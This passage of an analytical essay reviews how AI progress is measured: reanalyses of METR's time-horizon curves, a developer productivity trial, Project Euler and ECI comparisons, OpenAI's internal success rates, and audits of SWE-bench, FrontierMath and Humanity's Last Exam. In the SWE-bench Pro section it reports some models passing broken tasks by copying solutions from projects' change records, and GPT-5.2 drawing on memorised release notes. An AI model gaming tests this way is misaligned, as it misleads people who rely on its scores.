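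METR reports that fixing the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to make weak models' horizons too low, because a flatter curve reaches 50% at too short a task length when most tasks are beyond the system. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals a little over one month of progress. That is small compared with the uncertainty about which tasks belong in the suite, which often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

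After finding one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that could change the results. He found that the curve depends heavily on tasks that should be trivial. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When he replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

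Kwa's January note on the method's limitations describes a similar quirk. METR (2026) fits only two parameters per AI system, so the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately, and a system that improves on tasks it passes 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa would prefer a flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR hadn't adopted one, partly because the 80% horizon was something of an afterthought and partly because it wanted a method readers could easily understand.

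Barry tried eleven other ways to fit the curve. For recent models, the reasonable fits reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons were the most sensitive to the choice of fit because the model was closest to the end of the task range. The table shows some of its results.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
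| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| SIMEX correction for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| SIMEX correction, with the same slope for all AI systems | 7 hours 51 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the SIMEX correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these changes lower the horizon. The resulting estimates stay within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is only just above the lower bound. Barry's results suggest that the true horizon is more likely to be below METR's central estimate of 12 hours than above it.

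The drop on private tasks raises the suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 had seen the public ones in training. Nearly all of the gap comes from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every time and Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no signs that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, because the RE-Bench tasks mostly involve making programs run better, which the model is unusually good at. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's answer, but they can more safely conclude from the same numbers that five tasks accounted for most of a 40% difference in the leading model's horizon.

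In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that it was impossible to know whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

### Time and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their flexible curve is a spline, which consists of smoothly joined pieces. With p and t as before, the simpler of their two models is

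log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI system has its own ability α, and all of them share β and the spline f. The spline can be flat or steep but cannot turn downwards, so a longer task is never easier on average. Barry had also tried splines, but they did not improve on the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because he fitted a separate spline for each AI system instead of one for all of them.

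Their other model uses item-response theory, a set of methods for standardised tests that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The model predicts a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, but allows the task and its whole family of similar tasks to be harder or easier than predicted. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. All of an AI system's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under the usual assumption that runs are independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six tasks.

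Both models show the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so they give substantially different estimates for six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

A flexible curve will nearly always match the data it was fitted to better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian scored the models on held-back data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. Keeping families together meant that a model couldn't do well on a task just because it had been fitted to a near-copy. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success gets 0.04 if the run passes and 0.64 if it fails.

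Both new models scored better than a version of METR's curve in which all AI systems have the same slope. They did so on all 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. METR's headline method, which lets the slope vary, did worse than the shared-slope version on 11 of the 12. The new models' improvement is largest for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but for most individual systems it is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the three curves are almost the same. The results therefore mainly revise the part of the chart that covers the GPT-4 era, and have little bearing on whether the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is accurate.

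Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth. Their models do not use release dates, so growth over time appears only when they plot the results. They also assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are well measured, both of which critics such as Witkin dispute.

One of their results can be read as support for METR's line. When they plotted the ability α from the item-response model, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. They suggest that METR may be charting ability unintentionally. On this reading, the chart records progress well, but its units are less reliable, and "15 minutes" on the axis should not be taken literally. They also see no reason why the roughly linear relationship between time and difficulty should continue beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks at the time.

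Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, challenges the growth curve. He fitted four models of progress over time to the January 2026 data. They fit about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. This is compatible with a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, which says that many different curves for success against task length still give an exponential trend. The comment is about how to calculate each AI system's horizon, while Moss's analysis is about how to extend the trend in those horizons. Better statistics can improve the horizon estimates, but can't show which forecast is right when the models fit the past equally well.

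Moss also claims in the title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Zhao traces this to the difference between a typical task and a randomly chosen one. Some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length, so a system might be nearly certain to pass a typical ten-minute task yet pass only 80% of all ten-minute tasks. The 80% horizon can legitimately be defined either way, but the two results can differ by a factor of about ten. Someone who wants to know how long a task can be before an AI system becomes unreliable has to decide which definition they mean.

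### Repeated runs and overlapping releases

Some researchers have used METR's curve to study how AI agents fail during a task. As Zhao recounts, Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on, which would make agents more likely to complete very long tasks than his earlier model predicted.

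Zhao shows that the curve can't support the later conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent has a 50% chance of getting through one hour of work on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones, that half of the tasks are hard, and that the risk of failure is constant within each task. The agent passes 71% of one-hour tasks and 55% of two-hour tasks, so the extra hour seems to remove 23% of its successes. Between 8 and 16 hours, each extra hour seems to remove only about 8%. The apparent risk falls because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy group, even though the agent's risk on any given task stays the same.

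Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If the risk is constant, passing two runs of a one-hour task is as hard as passing one run of a two-hour task. The curve for passing twice therefore reaches any given success rate at half the task length of the curve for passing once, a gap of exactly one doubling. The gap is at least one doubling if the average risk declines during a task, and at most one if it rises.

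In METR's data, Zhao found no AI system whose 95% interval for this gap was entirely above one doubling. For the five strongest systems in the 2025 data, the intervals were entirely below one doubling when Zhao compared runs that METR had started at different times. This suggests a rising risk, but it could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes people. In the January 2026 data, nine of the ten strongest systems had intervals below one doubling when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Zhao has not identified the reason for this difference, which could be a different mix of tasks or errors in the human times. All these results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm.

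A pattern that appears in both releases should not be counted as confirmed twice, because the releases share 155 tasks (about two thirds of the January 2026 suite) and 1,707 runs. Most of the runs are new, so agreement between the releases is good evidence that the pattern is not a fluke of particular runs. It is much weaker evidence against a fault in the tasks, because a misleading instruction or a bad scorer in a shared task can affect both releases.

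Zhao's paper also needs checking. AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the mathematics, code and drafting, although Zhao reports having personally checked the proofs and results. The code is public. Like METR's work, a reanalysis becomes more trustworthy when someone other than its author has rerun it.

### The trial of software developers

METR's other widely cited result comes from a 2025 experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

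The developers believed the opposite. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. This difference is hard to explain away, because the same people worked both with and without AI, and tasks were assigned at random rather than chosen by the developers.

The size of the slowdown is much less certain. The trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, and one person's tasks resemble each other, as repeated runs of one AI system do. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. In an October 2026 reanalysis, the interval just includes zero.

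Moving the end of the interval from just above zero to just below it makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, although it decides whether people call the result statistically significant. Anyone who cited the trial as proof that AI slows developers down was already claiming too much. The finding about developers' beliefs holds up better. The interval still excludes a time saving of 20%, so the developers were wrong about how much AI had helped them even if it hadn't slowed them down. This is a reason to be careful with self-reported productivity gains, including those from Anthropic's staff.

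The trial also tested tools from early 2025, which better models have since replaced. METR ran a follow-up, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data on how AI affects developers' speed. The newer results leaned towards a speed-up, but they have a selection problem. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand.

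Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves her 25% of her time. If she holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, only a third of those she submits benefit from it, and the measured saving falls to 17%. If she holds back all of them, it falls to zero. METR can still assign the submitted tasks at random and compare them fairly, but the result no longer describes her work as a whole.

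The follow-up therefore probably understates how much AI helps, at least for people who avoid working without it. Reanalysis can do little about this, because any correction depends on a guess about how long the tasks missing from the data would have taken with and without AI.

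## New measurements with other tasks, people and methods

Reanalysing METR's data does not remove any faults in its tasks or human completion times. New data could expose such faults, and a few groups have now calculated time horizons from other tasks.

METR made one such attempt itself in July 2025, when it estimated horizons in several fields besides software. The tasks were new, but many of the human times were guesses by annotators (people who label benchmark questions). The study can suggest whether horizons are rising in other fields too, but it's a weak check on METR's method because the team was not independent and could have made the same mistake in both studies.

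The UK's AI Security Institute, a separate organisation, has measured horizons in cybersecurity. It first estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, then revised this to every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too. This supports METR's finding of rapid growth but leaves the rate very uncertain. Over two years, horizons would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

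### Fifty mathematics problems

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, changed the tasks, the people and the AI runs. They used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose users combine mathematics and programming to find a single number. The AI results, 3,840 attempts by 26 models or versions of models, came from MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on recent mathematics problems. For the human times, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times published on the Project Euler website for each problem. They then fitted the same type of curve as METR.

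Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours on the Project Euler problems, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The results are compatible because the human times come from different groups. METR times a few hired professionals per task, whereas the Project Euler times come from the five fastest of everyone who tried. If METR's professionals would take three or four times as long as those five people on the same problems, that alone would account for the difference. Both estimates are also imprecise. The 90% interval on Project Euler runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours, and only three or four of the 50 problems take people longer than the leading models' horizons.

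The trend is a better test. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the longest horizon on Project Euler rose from about 5 minutes to 4.3 hours, and the fitted line doubles about every 75 days. On METR's tasks, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.6 over nearly the same year gives a doubling every 100 to 125 days. Both sets of data therefore show very fast growth, and the new data suggest that it was even faster on the Project Euler problems. But the line is fitted to only seven points, and Holmes and Schmitt present it as a description of their data rather than a stable law.

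The human times might have made the trend too steep. Project Euler starts its clock when it publishes a problem, even if a user first opens the problem the next morning. On a 20-minute problem, the five fastest users probably started at once and worked without a break. On a ten-hour problem, their recorded times could include meals, sleep or a late start. The records would then exaggerate the times for long problems most, which would distort the doubling time. If g in the earlier formula were 0.75, the true doubling time would be 100 days instead of 75. The trend could also be too shallow, if the five fastest people on the hardest problems are unusually strong even by the website's standards. Holmes and Schmitt consider the human times their study's largest limitation.

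The models' release dates could also distort the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model on the line, came out before Project Euler had published any of the 50 problems, while GPT-5.4, the last, came out after it had published most of them. If solutions got into training data, they could have helped GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would make progress look faster than it was.

The study also shows how much a harness can matter. GPT-5 had a horizon of 34 minutes when MathArena only gave it the problem, and 1 hour 26 minutes inside a program that let it work in several steps. For Grok 4 Fast, the horizon rose from 19 minutes to 1 hour 44 minutes, more than two doublings. The comparisons were not controlled, because the number of attempts and other details also differed. Still, two careful teams with different harnesses could probably get quite different horizons for the same model.

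Holmes and Schmitt checked the shape of METR's curve by fitting a simpler one. Like Toby Ord's 2025 proposal, it assumes that a model has a constant chance of going wrong for each hour the task would take a human. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64%. This curve gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of 4.1 hours, close to the 4.3 hours from METR's method, although the result ranged from 3.8 to 5 hours depending on how they grouped the problems. The simpler curve fitted many models well but fitted GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 noticeably worse.

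They also measured how much work the models did. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that AI systems' search for a proof slows down more than a human's as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt tested a version of this idea with the equation

t_machine = a × t_human^b

where t_machine is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model generates per correct answer. Gowers's suggestion implies that b is above 1, but it was below 1 for 20 of 25 models. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, which means that a problem that takes people ten times as long needs only about 4.4 times as many tokens. So human time does predict how much work a problem is for AI, though not in direct proportion. The fit leaves out problems that a model failed more than half the time, so it says little about the hardest ones.

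### Agreement with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, is another way to test METR's trend. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI estimates the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

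To compare this with METR's trend, we need to convert points into horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, as a rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to the roughly four months that METR's recent data suggest.

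That agreement is only limited evidence, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested. If their horizons had grown half as fast, the rule would have been ten points per doubling, and the converted ECI would have agreed with METR's slower trend instead. A better test is whether the rule correctly predicts the horizons of models not used to derive it.

Both measures also rise over time, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Comparing models released in the same few months would be more informative. If the models with higher ECI scores also have longer horizons, the two measures probably capture something in common beyond the release date.

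Errors in METR's human completion times or scorers cannot have raised ECI scores, but training models on problems like those in the benchmarks could have raised both measures. Some benchmarks in the index may also use problems similar to METR's. The two measures cover many of the same models, so adding a benchmark to the index gives more information about each model but no new models for testing the trend.

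Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem with both scales. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on an AI index is the same gain in capability at the bottom and the top. One model can be clearly better than another even if there is no good answer to how much better. So two measures can rank every model identically without establishing that progress is exponential.

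This matters most when people use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is a reasonable guess, not a second measurement of the horizon, and it assumes that the link between index points and doublings continues beyond the tasks for which anyone has checked it.

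### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also measure how often AI agents succeed at their employees' own work. OpenAI did this in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and updated the figures in a second *Research acceleration* report that November. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

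Because these are not test tasks, a company can't inflate the results by training on a benchmark. But the human times are less reliable than METR's, because they are all estimates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly messy tasks, the published success rates are too high. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's agents work alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as tasks completed without human intervention, so the two reports' success rates may not be comparable.

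The November results varied greatly by type of work:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that the tasks researchers give to agents may have changed as the models improved. With differences this large, such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose a team gives its agents only monitoring tasks and coding tasks for systems that run models. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from a quarter to three quarters, the team's success rate rises from about 39% to 66%, even if the agents haven't improved. A change in the mix can also hide progress, because harder tasks lower a better model's success rate. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly giving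 agents longer and higher-level tasks.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by keeping a sample of its March tasks and giving them to the October agents. It would need to restore the code as it stood in March and make sure the agents could not find the finished work.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam argues, using data from inside companies, that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about both current capabilities and future progress. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the ECI would be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

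The 33-fold gap compares OpenAI's data with a prediction, based on the ECI, of what METR would have measured. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. That gap is still very large, though it compares models from different companies.

Part of the 33-fold gap may come from differences in expertise. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates are for an expert who knows the company's code, a factor of ten would reduce the gap to about 3.3-fold. But ten is the high end, and the correction doesn't apply if the estimates are for a newcomer.

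Doubling every four months would also close the gap in about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. The claim that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly is therefore more important than the gap itself, because if it is true, the gap will keep widening.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For each month, the table is based on METR's type of curve, drawn through OpenAI's two published success rates. Each rate is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

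| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly grows. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. The 80% figures are especially uncertain, because they extend a curve drawn through two points to much shorter tasks. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards.) Even so, the same success rates can support a claim of rapid progress or of near-stagnation.

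An 80% horizon at work also depends on problems unrelated to length. If 15% of tasks are impossible because of unclear instructions or broken tools, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam made his adjustment for this reason. Errors in estimated task times have a similar effect because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the curve.

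The main reply to Naam is that benchmarks and company data measure different things. METR gives every model the same self-contained tasks, while employees choose what to delegate and may change their minds about what they want. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's November update found a similar divide between checkable tasks and tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and is harder to use when success is unclear.

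METR makes the same distinction in its investigation of Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). OpenAI's figures also fit this reply. Its internal ECI is rising slightly faster than Epoch AI's, but its agents still fail at most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

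Naam accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmarks, so the reply answers only part of his argument. It defends METR's measurements, but not using them to predict when AI will automate research. To make that prediction, a forecaster has to show how gains on tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work, and OpenAI's data give a reason to expect that much of the gain will be lost. The data don't yet show whether this loss is growing, because the series covers only a few months and the tasks may have changed.

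### What a full replication would involve

The Project Euler study used new data, but its problems are very different from METR's and its human times come from public records. A full replication of Kwa and colleagues' result would need new people to time METR's tasks, new tasks written to the same specification, and a separate team to run the models.

To time the tasks, the new team should recruit people outside METR's professional network and assign them to tasks at random. Random assignment would prevent stronger people from systematically getting the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. The team should also keep every failed attempt and record why it ended.

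METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Four human attempts at each would take at least 992 hours and cost $50,000 to $99,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses. Four attempts at each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 12,800 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person, and cost $640,000 to $1.28 million. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

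New tasks would show how much the result depends on the ones METR chose. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Other people should write the new tasks from METR's specification and fix the set before testing any models, so that they can't select tasks that give the answer they expect. Plots like those Nguyen and Fithian recommend would then show whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI equally well in both sets.

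The team running the models should test them once with METR's harness and once with its own. If only the second result differs from METR's, the harness is the likely cause. If both differ, the team would need to check the model versions, the limits on each run and the scoring.

Whoever runs a replication should also decide beforehand what would count as a failure to replicate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is so wide that almost any plausible result would agree with it. The doubling time is easier to test. Over two years, a horizon doubles six times if it doubles every four months, but about three and a half times if it doubles every seven months. A replication could probably distinguish these rates even if each horizon is off by a factor of two, provided the older models can still be run.

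### Private tasks

Access to the tasks may be the hardest part to arrange. Most of them are private, which keeps AI companies from training on them, but an outside team can't time new people on tasks it isn't allowed to see. The team also can't easily write equivalent tasks from a general description, because details such as the wording of the instructions and the strictness of the scorer affect how hard a task is.

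METR could give the full set of tasks to an outside team under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would still have to trust that team but would no longer depend on METR alone. Each person who sees a task would add to the risk of leaks, and a replication with four new attempts per task needs many people.

Another approach is to publish tasks after using them. Project Euler similarly releases new problems on a fixed schedule. A model that finished training before a problem came out can't have been trained on it, and anyone can inspect the problem after its release. METR could retire some tasks each year and publish them with the human recordings and AI runs, if the participants agreed. Outsiders could then check old results in full while the current tasks stayed private. However, METR would have to keep replacing the tasks it published, and the longest ones, which most need checking, are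 the most expensive to replace.

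## Rerunning tests and rechecking their questions

A test question can have a wrong answer in its key or a scorer that rejects correct answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI rechecked three widely used benchmarks and found these faults in a large share of the questions. Other checkers reran the models without rechecking the questions, and sometimes got very different scores even where nobody had made a mistake.

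### Coding problems that reject correct solutions

In SWE-bench, an AI model reads a description of a real fault in an open-source program and tries to repair it. It passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests taken from the programmers' own repair. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require details that the description leaves out. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation",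 so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features beyond those described. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the programmers had repaired three at once and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the problems checked were ones a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests can cause such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, since this way of choosing problems would miss tests that are too lenient, which a model passes easily.

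Even a 16.4% share of faulty problems matters when scores are high. If no honest solution can pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score is 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may partly mean that models were running out of solvable problems, though it could look like a slowdown in AI progress.

Models can also pass a faulty problem if they have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions. No single adjustment would correct the old scores, because faulty tests lower them and memorised solutions raise them.

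OpenAI was not an independent checker, because it had published SWE-bench Verified and its models are tested on it. It had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark, though doing so could help excuse its models' failures.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the advice after checking that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they are too low if the filter missed any broken tasks.

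*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, found a similar result, with 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures are higher partly because they include tasks with lenient tests, which a model can pass with an incomplete repair. Without those tasks, the figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

The best model's score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score only 75% to 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks, by guessing what the tests required or by finding the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* supports the second explanation, reporting that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because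 some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### FrontierMath's error rate

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that mathematicians had re-reviewed a random sample of the problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

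Selection can't explain this rate, because Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark. Chance probably doesn't explain the low rate in 2024 either, because if 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would contain about eight faulty ones. Epoch AI added problems after the 2024 check, and the newer ones may have been worse, but the earlier reviewers probably overlooked many errors. A random sample gives the right error rate only if the reviewers can recognise an error, and these problems take specialists hours or days to solve.

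Outsiders had little chance of noticing, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private and needed OpenAI's written permission to share those OpenAI had commissioned. The estimate of 1 in 20 stood for about 18 months, until Epoch AI itself revised it.

Outsiders have had more success checking Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. Its experts found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answer to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Some of those answers may still be right, since published research can also be wrong. FutureHouse had also tested its own agents on the questions, so it had some stake in the result.

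| Benchmark | Questions checked | Who checked them | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | Its publisher, an AI developer | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | An AI developer | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro | All | An outsider | 15% to 24% |
| FrontierMath, 2024 | A random sample | Its creator | About 5% |
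| FrontierMath, 2026 | All 350 | Its creator | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology | A company that had tested its agents on them | 29% |

People are more likely to check a benchmark they already suspect, and more likely to publish the result if they find problems. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to benchmarks that nobody has rechecked, including METR's tasks. But they show that expert review before publication is weak protection against errors, since SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath had both gone through it.

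### OpenAI's score for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Most rival models scored about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10% from its own test.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* cautions that Epoch AI's lower score for o3 doesn't mean OpenAI lied. The results OpenAI published in December included a score that matched Epoch AI's, but a higher one made the news. The higher score also seems to have come from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the public one.

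Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three further reasons why the scores might differ. OpenAI might have used a better harness, or let the model work longer on each problem. OpenAI also tested o3 on 180 problems from an earlier version of FrontierMath, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from a later one.

The different problems cannot account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included those 180 problems and o3 failed all of the other 110, it would still score 15.5%. To score 10%, it must also have failed some problems that the December version had solved. A weaker model, a simpler harness or less computing time could each explain that, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI found a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had scored at 32%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes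 Epoch AI as saying of OpenAI's testing, "We lack full insight into their methods."

Epoch AI's retest showed that people using the public o3 in an ordinary setup should not expect the result OpenAI had announced. It could not show that the announced result was false, because Epoch AI did not repeat OpenAI's test.

Another reason to be wary of the 25% was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch AI asked before it launched FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only in time for the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the funding, but did not explain until later that OpenAI owned the problems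 and could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI concedes that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI promised only verbally not to train its models on FrontierMath's problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI lacks the solutions to some of the problems, which allows a partial check. If its models had learned from the solutions it has, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the easier three of the benchmark's four tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53.

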